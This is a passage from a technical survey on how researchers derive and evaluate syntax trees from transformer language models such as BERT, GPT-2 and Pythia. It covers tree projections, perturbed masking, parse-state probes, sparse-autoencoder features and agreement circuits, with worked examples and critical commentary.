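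A transformer can be compared with a tree-structured network, an older design that builds up a sentence's vector phrase by phrase. Such a network computes a vector for "the garden" from the vectors for "the" and "garden", combines it with the vector for "in", and continues up the tree. Its vector for "the garden" is the same in every sentence, since no other words go into it. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the sentence. But if training has led the transformer to work in roughly the same way as a tree-structured network, its vectors for "the garden" should hardly change when attention to the rest of the sentence is blocked.

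To test this, the researchers run the transformer on the whole sentence and add up the vectors for "the" and "garden". They then block attention from these two words to the rest of the sentence and add up the new vectors. The difference between the two sums is called the span contextual invariance, or SCI, of the phrase. Despite the name, a low value means that context has little effect. A tree's SCI is the sum over its phrases:

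```
SCI(S, T) = Σ_{p in T}  d( v_p in context, v_p without context )
```

S is the sentence, T a tree, p a phrase in the tree and d the cosine distance, which is zero if two vectors point in the same direction. The tree projection is the binary tree with the lowest total. The program approximates it by splitting the sentence into the two parts with the lowest combined SCI and repeating this within each part. With invented values for "slept in the garden", the first step is:

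| Split | SCI of left part | SCI of right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| slept / in the garden | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| slept in / the garden | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| slept in the / garden | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The procedure chooses the first split. Within "in the garden", suppose that "in" has an SCI of 0.25 and "in the" has 0.50. Splitting after "in" then gives 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and splitting after "the" gives 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. The first sum is lower, so the resulting tree is [slept [in [the garden]]].

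Murty and colleagues prove that the lowest total SCI is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the transformer. They show that a large enough tree-structured network could produce exactly the context-free vector for every phrase. Its error would then equal the total SCI, and the best network can't do worse. A low total therefore guarantees that a good tree-structured approximation exists, so the researchers don't have to train one to find out.

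A low total alone could be misleading, though, because a model that ignored context entirely would have a low SCI for every group of words, and every tree would fit it equally well. Murty and colleagues define a tree score as the average SCI of random trees minus the SCI of the projected tree. The score is high only if some groupings are much less sensitive to context than others.

They trained transformers from scratch on three tasks. COGS pairs artificial English sentences, such as "A cookie was blessed", with logical formulas. M-PCFGSET consists of nested instructions for rearranging lists. GeoQuery pairs real questions about US geography with database queries, but has only 434 training examples. The part of each model that reads the input had two, four or six layers. Seven of the eight models became more tree-like during training. The exception was a four-layer model trained on GeoQuery.

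On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the projected trees also came to agree better with the reference trees during training. Their final agreement was still modest compared with the baseline:

| Trees, bracketing F1 (%) | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching baseline | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random binary trees | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The projections beat the right-branching baseline only on COGS, and by only 0.4 points. On GeoQuery, they scored far below it and not much better than random trees. But F1 and the tree score measure different things, because a model's computation may follow a tree that differs from the annotated one. On M-PCFGSET, the projections agreed with the reference trees better than a probe trained on those trees did.

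Murty and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use reference trees. In the first, they added noise to the input vector for one word and measured how much the vector for another changed. In six of the eight models, the effect was larger if the two words shared a phrase in the projected tree than if they were equally far apart but in different phrases. There was little difference when the phrases came from random trees. In the second, they compared versions of a four-layer model saved during training on COGS and GeoQuery. A version's tree score was a better predictor of its performance on new combinations of familiar parts than its accuracy on ordinary test examples was. These results support the projections more strongly than the F1 scores do, although the correlation doesn't show that a tree-like computation caused the better performance.

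These transformers learned to turn inputs into formulas, lists or queries, so none of them was a language model. When Murty and colleagues trained similar models on COGS and GeoQuery to predict hidden words, none of the five models' trees moved closer to the reference trees, and only two of the models became more tree-like. The datasets were tiny for language modelling, so this result is weak evidence about BERT or larger models. But the clearest evidence for tree-like computation comes from models whose task already required them to work out a formula or a nested instruction.

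### Choices that affect the tree

Avoiding a trained probe removes one source of doubt, but each method still depends on decisions made by researchers.

| Choice | Perturbed masking | Neighbour distances | Tree projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Euclidean or change in probability | Five options | Cosine |
| Layer | BERT's output vectors, or layer 11 for Dai and colleagues | Any layer, chosen with annotated trees | Final layer, with attention blocked above a threshold layer |
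| Decoder | Links with the highest impact, or cuts with low impact across them | Split at the largest distance | Split with the lowest SCI |
| Output | Dependency or constituency tree | Binary constituency tree | Binary constituency tree |
| Use of annotated trees | Supply the root | Select the distance, layer and attention head | Select the threshold layer and training checkpoint |

To compute tree projections, Murty and colleagues block attention to the rest of the sentence only above a threshold layer, because they found that adjusting this threshold often gave significantly better trees. Unless the threshold is zero, some context reaches the supposedly context-free vectors through the lower layers. A phrase can then have a different vector in each sentence, so the proof, which requires a single vector per phrase, no longer strictly applies.

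Every decoder must return a tree, which affects the result even if everything else is right. If "She", "has" and "slept" all have strong impacts on one another, a dependency decoder must drop one of the three links because together they form a loop. The Penn Treebank can represent a list such as "apples, pears and plums" as one phrase with several equal parts, but a binary decoder can't. A model may represent both readings of "The girl saw the man with the telescope", but the decoder will return only one.

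Researchers can also study attention without deriving a tree from it. Cherniavskii and colleagues (2022), whose work Millière reviews, treated attention weights as a network of connections and measured properties of its shape. These measurements helped a program distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. But they don't show which words form a phrase, so they can't replace a tree for every purpose.

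Millière classes all these parameter-free methods as correlational, including perturbed masking, which hides a word and measures what changes. This shows that the word affects the activation, but the researchers build the tree afterwards from many such measurements. They never intervene on the tree itself to test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

### Left-to-right models

Perturbed masking doesn't transfer easily to the left-to-right models behind most current systems. Hiding a word in these models has no effect on the activations of the words before it, so half of the impact matrix is zero regardless of what the model has learned. *Perturbation* (2026), which introduces a different perturbation technique, similarly reports that its current implementation can't handle tasks in left-to-right models that depend on context from both sides, such as identifying the sense of a word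 from what follows it. A possible solution is echo embeddings, where researchers give the model the sentence twice and take the activations from the second copy.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several steps, are closer to BERT in this respect. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much the prediction for one hidden token changes when another is revealed. This is nearly the reverse of perturbed masking, which hides a second word. The paper uses the measure to check whether existing rules for choosing which tokens to fill in first already account for such dependencies, not to build a tree. It turned to this measure after an attention-based method did not consistently outperform simpler ones, so attention may be a poor guide to which words depend on each other in these models too.

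Methods that compare neighbours work on left-to-right models too, and Kim and colleagues included two versions of GPT-2. But in these models each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, and this restriction alone can produce phrase structure. Suppose an attention head has learned nothing and spreads its weight evenly over the available words. "She" then gives all its weight to itself, "has" gives half to each of two words, "slept" gives a third to each of three, and so on. The Hellinger distances between neighbouring patterns, one of the measures Kim and colleagues used, are about 0.54, 0.43, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.30. Because these distances fall from left to right, the method returns the right-branching tree and scores 100% on the running example. Kim and colleagues' random baseline wouldn't reveal this effect, because it used XLNet, which can attend to words on both sides. A fair test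 of a left-to-right model needs a random baseline with the same restriction on attention.

More recent work derives trees from larger language models, with less emphasis on parsing. *StructLens* (2026) builds a tree over the tokens at each layer, using how close their activations are. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) applies the method to compare layers and models, and defines the similarity between tokens i and j as

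```
A_ij = 1 / (1 + ‖h_i − h_j‖)   if i comes before j,   otherwise 0
```

The method then finds the tree with the highest total similarity. Links can run only from earlier tokens to later ones, so they cannot form a loop. The best tree therefore attaches each token to the earlier token with the closest activation, and any other formula in which similarity falls with distance would give the same tree.

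The restriction to earlier tokens rules out most conventional parses. In "She has slept in the garden", UD attaches "has", "in" and "the" to later words, but StructLens has to attach each of them to an earlier one. At most two of the five UD links can appear in its tree, so its UUAS can't exceed 40% on this sentence, however well the model encodes UD syntax. Under SUD, four of the five links are possible. The restriction would make a comparison with a treebank misleading, though it isn't a flaw for StructLens's stated purpose of summarising how each layer organises its tokens.

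*StructLens* instead examines whether connected parts of the tree cover unbroken stretches of text, as phrases usually do. It calculates the share that do so among all connected parts of a chosen size, such as four tokens. In a seven-token tree where every token depends on the first, there are 20 connected parts of four tokens, and only one covers an unbroken stretch. In a chain linking each token to the next, all of them do. The measure needs no annotated tree, and the middle layers stand out on it. But since a chain gets the highest possible value, a high share could mean that a layer groups words into phrases or only that neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

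## Structure that changes across words, layers and training

Wu and colleagues use perturbed masking to derive trees from the model, but they get only one tree per sentence from a given version of BERT. Other researchers look for structure that changes from word to word, from layer to layer or during training. Studies of one kind of change usually hold the others fixed. For example, researchers studying changes during training test each saved version of a model on the same inputs.

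### What a finished tree leaves out

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "Even though the band left the party went on". Up to "party", the sentence seems to mean that the band left the party. The next word, "went", rules this out because it would then have no subject. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, and people reading one slow down at the word that rules out their first interpretation.

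The table shows how the words group under each reading. Words in the same brackets are already connected by dependency links. The table omits "even though" because it attaches to "left" in both readings.

| Latest word | "The party" is the object of "left" | "The party" is the subject of a new clause |
|---|---|---|
| band | [the band] | [the band] |
| left | [the band left] | [the band left] |
| the | [the band left] [the] | [the band left] [the] |
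| party | [the band left the party] | [the band left] [the party] |
| went | impossible | [the band left the party went] |
| on | impossible | [the band left the party went on] |

A treebank records only the bottom right cell. Its tree links "party" to "went", not to "left", although linking "party" to "left" was a sensible guess before the model read "went". A researcher who used this tree to score a model that had read only as far as "party" would count that guess as an error.

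The finished tree also connects "the party" to the earlier words only through "went", so without that word the remaining links leave two separate groups. A spanning tree has to connect all the words, so any spanning tree for "the band left the party" contains at least one link that the finished tree lacks. In Dynamic Syntax, by contrast, linguists can describe an incomplete structure in its own right.

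*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) notes that even short sentences in simple grammars generally have many possible partial parses. Parsers that work word by word therefore keep a limited number of candidate parses, and the researcher sets the limit.

### Partial parses after each word

A left-to-right model can't revise its activation for "party" after reading "went", so it isn't obvious how the structure in its activations could change. Eisape and colleagues first studied this by training Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on GPT-2. Probe distances from the largest version, GPT-2 XL, correlated with tree distances at 0.85, the same as for BERT-base. In the example, the probe's tree linked "party" to "left" until "went" appeared, then linked it to "went".

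An example with invented distances shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for "left" and "party" are 1.5 apart. A new word, "went", then has an activation 1.1 from "party" and 1.3 from "left". The minimum spanning tree over the three words uses the two shorter links and drops the one between "left" and "party", even though the activations for those two words have not changed.

This probe still has to return a connected tree, and it gives no probabilities for competing readings. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that can leave groups unconnected. The parser keeps its groups in a stack, with the newest on top, and has three actions. GEN adds the next word as a new group. LEFT-ARC joins the top two groups and makes the head of the newer one the head of both. RIGHT-ARC joins them the other way round, so that the older group supplies the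 head. The example goes as follows:

```
GEN the   GEN band    LEFT-ARC       [the band]
GEN left  LEFT-ARC                   [the band left]
GEN the   GEN party   LEFT-ARC       [the band left] [the party]

then either
RIGHT-ARC                            [the band left the party]
or
GEN went  LEFT-ARC    LEFT-ARC       [the band left the party went]
```

The actions so far fully specify the partial tree. After "party", RIGHT-ARC makes "the party" the object of "left", while GEN leaves it free to become the subject of the next verb. "The party" can still become the object after GEN, because if the sentence continues with "that was raging", the parser must attach those words to "party" before it can attach "party" to "left".

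Eisape and colleagues trained three probes on action sequences from the Penn Treebank, each with a different assumption about how GPT-2 might encode a partial parse:

- The geometric probe uses distances and depths like Hewitt and Manning's. It tends to join two groups if their heads are close, and to make the shallower word the head.
- The MLP probe gives the activations of the same two head words to a small neural network, which can combine them in any way it learns.
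- The no-stack probe receives the activations of all the words so far, along with the earlier actions, and has to learn which words matter.

The no-stack probe predicted individual actions best. But when Eisape and colleagues used the probes to parse whole sentences, keeping up to ten candidate parses after each word, the MLP probe attached more words to the correct head. They take this as evidence that GPT-2 represents syntax in a stack-like way.

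The parsing result does not fully support that conclusion. A program outside GPT-2 maintains the stack and selects the two activations that the MLP probe reads. The result shows that those activations contain much of the information needed for the next action, but GPT-2 might not keep track of the groups itself. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) similarly objects that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to encode.

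### Testing the partial parses against predictions

Eisape and colleagues also compared the probes with GPT-2's predictions. They replaced "left" with a verb such as "performed", which doesn't normally take an object, so "the party" should be the subject of a new clause. GPT-2 gave the continuation "went on" a lower probability after "left" than after "performed", and the MLP probe's probabilities for the decisive parser action shifted in the same direction. However, changing the verb did not affect the probability GPT-2 gave to continuations that fit the object reading, so the probe matched GPT-2's predictions only for the new-clause reading.

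The researchers then adjusted GPT-2's activations in small steps before it predicted the next word, to make the probe assign a higher probability to one of the partial parses. If GPT-2 uses the information the probe detects, adjusting the activations towards the subject reading should make "went on" more likely.

With the MLP probe, the edits had the predicted effect for both readings at several layers of both GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of GPT-2, where continuations that fit the subject reading became about eight times as likely on average. (Eisape and colleagues also give this change as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of about 20, while a factor of eight is 3 bits.) Edits based on the other two probes did not have the expected effects, and Eisape and colleagues describe even the successful edits' effects as small in absolute terms.

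The edits may still have changed something narrower than a partial tree, such as whether GPT-2 expects "left" to have an object.

Hanna and Mueller looked for syntactic information without assuming in advance how a partial parse would be encoded. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. An autoencoder learns only from the model's activations, and the researchers then labelled the features by reading the texts on which each was most active. In Pythia-70m, a small left-to-right model, they found features that were active on subjects, on objects and at the ends of subordinate clauses.

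For a fragment such as "After the politician signed the bill", a comma as the next token indicates that "the bill" is an object, while "was" indicates that it is a subject. Pythia-70m normally gave the comma the higher probability. When Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off, and moved the end of the clause to the verb, "was" became more likely. Changing the same number of random features did not have this effect.

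In ambiguous fragments, features for both readings were active at once. Hanna and Mueller also trained their own version of the MLP probe, which gave both readings moderate probability at every layer except the last. A single tree for the fragment could show only one of the readings.

The selected features don't account for the model's behaviour very well. A score of 1 would mean that they reproduce the full model's preference, but they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. They influence the prediction, but the complete mechanism includes many other features.

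Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a model corrects its first reading of a garden-path sentence. They asked Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, yes/no questions about the finished sentences, and it answered 83.3% correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other. The features behind these answers overlapped with those behind the earlier predictions by only 0% and 0.2%, and many just made "Yes" or "No" more likely. Gemma-2-2b didn't seem to repair its first analysis or build a new syntactic one. The finished tree may therefore describe the sentence correctly but not describe anything the model uses to answer questions about it.

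In a bidirectional model, the activations of earlier words change when researchers add a word and run the model again. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) fed sentences to RoBERTa one word at a time and recorded how far a token's vector moved at each step. They compared garden-path sentences with unambiguous versions that had the same meaning. The vectors differed most around the ambiguous words and became more similar again towards the end.

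A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of sentence from these movements with 98.5% accuracy, and with 99.8% on a second dataset. When Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the steps, accuracy fell to about 56%. The unambiguous sentences often contained the word "that", which the classifier could have used to identify them, but the researchers argue that this clue would have survived the shuffling. The shuffling might have disrupted it, though, because the classifier processes neighbouring steps together and "that" could affect several in a row. The movements depend on word order and require no annotated tree, but they don't show which words the model groups together.

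### Small and large parts of the tree across layers

*Derivational Probing* examines how syntactic structure changes from layer to layer in BERT, which has the whole sentence available at every layer. It separates two parts of a dependency tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the macro-syntactic structure consists of the links from the main verb to its direct dependents, caused–concert and caused–stir. The micro-syntactic structures are the links within the subject (concert–the) and within the object (stir–a and stir–major).

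The study considers three hypotheses. If BERT works bottom-up, the links inside the subject and object should become decodable in lower layers than the links to the verb. If it works top-down, the links to the verb should come first. If it works in parallel, decoding of both kinds of link should improve at about the same rate.

To compare them, the study trains a structural probe for each layer. The probe's input is a weighted average of the activations from the bottom layer up to that layer, so it measures what has become available so far. The study builds a tree from the probe's distances and calculates a separate UUAS for each part. It then computes the expected layer, a measure from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*:

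```
E = Σ_ℓ  ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))  /  (S(L) − S(0))
```

S(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ, and L is the last layer. The formula averages the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where the score improves more. Here is an example with invented scores for a model with four layers:

| UUAS (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside the subject and object | 40 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.25 |
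| Links to the main verb | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 2.2 |

The links inside the subject and object gain 30 points at layer 1 and 10 at layer 2, which gives an average layer, weighted by gain, of (1 × 30 + 2 × 10)/40 = 1.25. The links to the verb improve at later layers, so this model would support the bottom-up hypothesis. The measure shows where a score improves across layers but not how high it gets.

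The study used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences of four common types. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-syntactic structure had the highest expected layer for every type, as the bottom-up hypothesis predicts. In two sizes of GPT-2, both parts had similar expected layers, which looks more like parallel construction.

Distance could also explain the BERT result. Links inside a noun phrase usually join words that are close together, while links to the main verb are often longer. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do worse on longer links, so short links may become decodable in BERT before long ones, wherever they are in the tree. Comparing small and large parts with links of the same length could distinguish between these explanations.

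The order may also vary between sentences. Tenney and colleagues found that, on average, information about parts of speech appears first in BERT, followed by parsing and then by properties more related to meaning, such as semantic roles. On individual sentences, however, BERT often used higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision.

*Derivational Probing* also tested whether the timing affects subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. Compared with successful cases, the links to the verb tended to emerge earlier when BERT-base failed and later when BERT-large failed. The study suggests that connecting the parts too early or too late is harmful. This is only a hypothesis for now, because it rests on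 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with opposite patterns.

### A circuit that changes during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined how models learn to choose the right verb form in sentences like "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". Hanna and Mueller define a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that reproduces the whole model's performance on a task, though in practice researchers look for a small set of components that accounts for most of that performance. For subject-verb agreement, the circuit must identify whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information to the position before the verb, and raise the probability of the matching verb form.

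Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1B and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M that differed in their random seeds. They measured each model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability, which they call the agreement gap. For "The key to the cabinet", it is positive if "is" is more likely than "are". They then intervened on a possible circuit C in two ways:

```
necessity    =  (G_base − G_average) / G_base
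sufficiency  =  (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_other)
```

G_base is the gap for the original sentence. G_average is the gap after the researchers replace the activations in C with their averages over many sentences, which removes the information about this subject. G_swapped is the gap after they instead replace those activations with the ones from the matching sentence with "keys". G_other is the gap when the model reads the sentence with "keys" itself, still calculated as "is" minus "are".

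In the final Pythia-1B, the average gap was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their counterparts. Averaging out one small circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping the circuit's activations changed the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%.

The models learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B had reached 99.0%, and the median of the ten smaller models was 96.9%. Accuracy then stayed high, ending at 94.8% for Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7% for the smaller models, but the components responsible kept changing. The table gives the number of neurons needed at the subject to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes when it transforms each token's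 vector separately. The leading attention head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step of Pythia-1B | Neurons needed | Leading attention head | Its score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49 |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51 |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43 |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55 |
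| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67 |

In all ten runs of Pythia-410M, the number of neurons was also lower at the end of training than at step 2,000. But in two runs with sudden setbacks, it rebounded from 12 to 30 and from 35 to 255, and the new sets contained almost none of the earlier neurons. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten runs.

The small circuit from the worked example contains 18 neurons and one attention head. Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is the complete mechanism. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses. It had a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia. It failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb.

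Scores on a benchmark of verb forms would change little after step 2,000, but a description of the circuit at that step would soon be out of date. A change in the circuit doesn't necessarily mean a change in the grammatical analysis, however. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia circuits kept the same underlying algorithm during training while their components changed. The agreement circuit also carries only the subject's number and does not provide a syntax tree for the sentence.

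### Dynamic methods and annotation

The table arranges the methods by where the structure comes from and what it may vary with.

| May vary with | Extracted or scored using annotated trees | Extracted without training on annotated trees |
|---|---|---|
| Model and sentence | Structural probe at a chosen layer | Perturbed masking |
| Words read so far | Parse-state probes (Eisape and colleagues) | Features (Hanna and Mueller); vector movements (Storer and Zimmerman) |
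| Layer | *Derivational Probing* | *StructLens* |
| Stage of training | UD probes on OLMo-2 (Matsuda and Asahara) | Agreement circuit (Yao and colleagues); tree projections (Murty and colleagues) |

The methods in the middle column can track changes in structure, but they describe those changes only in terms of trees fixed in advance. The parse-state probes are trained on the Penn Treebank, and *Derivational Probing* scores BERT against trees from an automatic parser. The parse-state probes also depend on the order in which their parser makes links. Another standard parser, arc-eager, can attach "party" to "left" before it is clear whether "that was raging" follows. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that such a parser might suit the model better.

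Of the dynamic methods in the right-hand column, only *StructLens* and tree projections produce trees. Yao and colleagues avoid annotated trees by scoring verb forms, but they still rely on linguistics to determine which noun is the subject and which verb form is correct.

None of these studies derives a tree after each word without using annotation. Researchers could try this by running perturbed masking on "Even though the band left the party", then again after adding "went". If BERT's analysis changes as the treebank's does, the impact between "left" and "party" should fall, and "party" and "went" should affect each other strongly. Researchers could see this in the impact matrix without a decoder. With a model trained on an artificial grammar, they would also know exactly which analyses were still possible after each word.

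## When a model's trees disagree with the linguists' trees

Perturbed masking builds trees by measuring how much hiding one word changes BERT's vector at another, and some researchers have interpreted these trees as a grammar internal to BERT. To test this idea, *What Does Parameter-Free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) compared such trees with UD trees for English. The two sets differed in several major ways that have no counterpart in linguistic theory. If BERT merely followed another formalism, such as SUD, the differences should have matched conventions that linguists recognise. Buder-Gröndahl therefore doubts that human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

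His doubt goes beyond the complaint that derived trees get low scores. But it depends on the trees being evidence about BERT, and they may be better evidence about the procedure that built them.

### How much structure the procedure loses

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, re-examined the version of perturbed masking that produces phrases. Their main tool, Roark-Hollingshead (RH) distance, turns a constituency tree into a list of numbers. Each number records how high in the tree a word joins the word before it:

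```
d_i = (h(w_{i−1}, w_i) − 2) / (h(root) − 1)
```

Here h(w_{i−1}, w_i) is the height of the smallest phrase that contains both words, and h(root) is the height of the whole tree. A word has height 1, its part-of-speech label has height 2, and each phrase is one higher than its highest part. For the running example this gives:

| Neighbouring words | Smallest phrase containing both | Height | RH distance |
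|---|---|---|---|
| She, has | the whole sentence | 7 | 5/6 |
| has, slept | has slept in the garden | 6 | 4/6 |
| slept, in | slept in the garden | 5 | 3/6 |
| in, the | in the garden | 4 | 2/6 |
| the, garden | the garden | 3 | 1/6 |

Niu and colleagues proved that these numbers completely determine an unlabelled binary tree. The smallest distance always belongs to two words that form a phrase of height 3. Here it is 1/6, so the height of the root must be 7. Replacing "the garden" with a single made-up word then lowers the height of every remaining phrase by one, and repeating this step recovers the whole tree.

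They used this to test Wu and colleagues' decoder. They replaced the information from BERT first with random vectors, and then with the RH distances of the annotated trees.

| Source of the tree | F1, short sentences (%) | F1, standard test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Decoder with BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Decoder with RH distances of the annotated trees | 67.0 | 50.1 |
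| Right-branching baseline, no decoder | 56.7 | 39.8 |

Niu and colleagues emphasise how little BERT gains over the right-branching baseline, but the third row seems at least as important. RH distances contain the whole structure of a binary tree, yet the decoder's output agreed with the annotation at an F1 of only 50.1% on the standard test set. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the decoder returns binary trees and the Penn Treebank allows flatter ones. The rest must come from the decoder or from the way the distances enter it. BERT's 42.1% therefore looks less poor when compared with 50.1% than with 100%. BERT's score is about three fifths of the way from the score for random vectors to the score for the annotated distances, though only about two fifths of the way on short sentences.

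BERT's trees resembled right-branching trees more than they resembled the annotated trees. On short sentences, their F1 was 78.6% when compared with right-branching trees and 58.0% when compared with the annotation. On the standard test set, the scores were 56.1% and 42.1%. Part of the resemblance to right-branching trees comes from the decoder, because Wu and colleagues built a right-branching bias into it.

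Perturbed masking assumes that words in the same phrase affect each other strongly. If so, neighbours that join low in the tree, such as "the" and "garden", should have large impacts on each other, and impact should have a strong negative correlation with RH distance. Niu and colleagues instead found weak positive correlations, between about 0.15 and 0.37 depending on the test set and the calculation method. This counts against using the impact between two neighbours as a sign of a phrase boundary. It is less damaging to the full procedure, which averages over all pairs of words. "In" and "the" might barely affect each other and still belong to one phrase, because both are strongly connected to "garden".

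Niu and colleagues also trained a neural network to write out the whole annotated tree from BERT's activations, RH distances, part-of-speech labels or combinations of these. With BERT's activations alone, the network got 2.4% of the trees exactly right, ignoring labels. Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information but not enough to reproduce syntax in its entirety. However, the low score doesn't show that BERT lacks the necessary information, because the network got only 7.7% of the trees right with RH distances alone, which do contain enough information. The evidence that BERT contains important syntactic information is also mixed. Adding BERT's activations to the other two inputs raised the share of well-formed outputs from 16.5% to 18.1% but lowered the share of exact matches from 8.0% to 5.5%.

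### Three explanations of a mismatch

A tree derived from a model's activations may differ from a treebank's because the extraction method distorts the model's structure, because the model has a different grammar, or because the model has no tree for the whole sentence. More than one of these explanations may be true, but we would expect different results from each.

If the method distorts the structure, changing the method but not the model should change the disagreement, and the method should also damage a known structure. The agreement of Wu and colleagues' trees with UD did vary with the choice of distance and decoder, and the decoder did damage the annotated trees in Niu and colleagues' test. For existing methods, distortion is therefore the best-supported explanation of at least part of the disagreement. This doesn't show what the undistorted structure would look like, or whether there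 is one. Distortion would no longer explain the disagreement if a method recovered known structures almost perfectly and still disagreed with UD when applied to BERT.

If the model has a different grammar, its departures from UD should be regular. It should treat a construction the same way with different words and in new sentences, and a second extraction method should find the same departures. The best evidence of this regularity comes from trained probes, not derived trees. Chen and Chin found a shorter distance between subject and verb in finite clauses with all 20 embedded verbs in 11 of their 13 models, and with at least 18 in the other two. The effects were modest, roughly 5–20% of the baseline distance, but random distortion would not produce such a consistent pattern.

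The account did not fit every model equally well. When Chen and Chin replaced the main verb's activation in Qwen3-4B with that of a verb that takes a finite clause, the distance grew instead of shrinking. They suspect that this model responds more to surface features or clause length. Phase theory, which they use to explain their results, is a theory of human grammar, so the results suggest that UD leaves something out but give no reason to think the models follow a grammar unlike any linguists have proposed.

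Buder-Gröndahl's discrepancies are different because linguists have no existing analysis that accounts for them. One could still attribute them to a grammar peculiar to BERT, but that would only restate the mismatch with UD unless somebody wrote down the grammar's rules and used them to predict BERT's trees for new sentences.

If the model has no tree for the whole sentence, researchers should find mechanisms for particular grammatical relations but nothing that reliably connects them. The decoder would then add connections that the model lacks, since it has to return a complete tree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the units that respond most to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven language models. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, relied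 on overlapping sets of units, and these units causally supported the models' performance. This result is compatible with a model that has no sentence tree, since such units might handle agreement without one, and with a model that builds a tree and uses the same units whenever two words in it have to agree.

The models trained on scrambled text that Kulmizev and Nivre discuss come from *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). The dependency probe scored somewhat better on the model trained on randomly drawn words than on one trained on shuffled sentences, although the margins of error overlapped. The random-word model could not learn which words tend to occur together, so information about individual words was evidently enough for a good part of the score. This weakens probe scores as evidence against the third explanation, but it doesn't show that models trained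 on ordinary text lack trees.

Some parameter-free methods test a single relation without building a tree. Millière describes one from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. Researchers build prototypes that embody a linguistic hypothesis and measure how similar the model's activations are to them. Lepori and McCoy (2020) used this method to show that the arrangement of BERT's activations reflects specific syntactic dependencies. This finding would hold whether or not BERT connects the dependencies into a tree.

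The results that best support a whole tree are the tree projections of Murty and colleagues, but they studied small transformers trained for tasks other than language modelling. For BERT and current language models, existing results do not rule out either of the last two explanations.

### What would make the "natural" syntax false

Wu and colleagues choose the second explanation when they call the extracted trees BERT's "natural" syntax. They replied to reviewers that the trees need not match human annotation. If so, low scores against that annotation don't count as evidence against the claim, and it needs another test that it could fail.

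Conflicting trees would count against the claim that the trees derived from BERT are its natural syntax. If two equally reasonable procedures give different trees for the same sentence, at most one of them can be. Wu and colleagues used more than one procedure. When they compared BERT's trees with UD, they took the root from the annotated tree. When they tested whether the trees help a program classify opinions, they chose the word that the other words affect most as the root, and they added a preference for short links. The choice of root matters because it determines which way the links point. Nothing in BERT justifies using the first procedure for grammar and the second for opinions.

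Finding that BERT contributed little beyond what the decoder supplies would also count against the claim. On the standard test set, BERT's trees score 12.4 points higher than trees from random vectors, which is evidence that they contain information from BERT. That information need not be a syntax, since word associations would also affect the trees.

The test on opinions shows only that BERT's trees are useful to another program. BERT itself might work quite differently. The most direct evidence against natural syntax would be that disturbing a pair of words linked in the tree affects BERT's predictions no more than disturbing an unlinked pair the same distance apart.

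### The scoring dilemma

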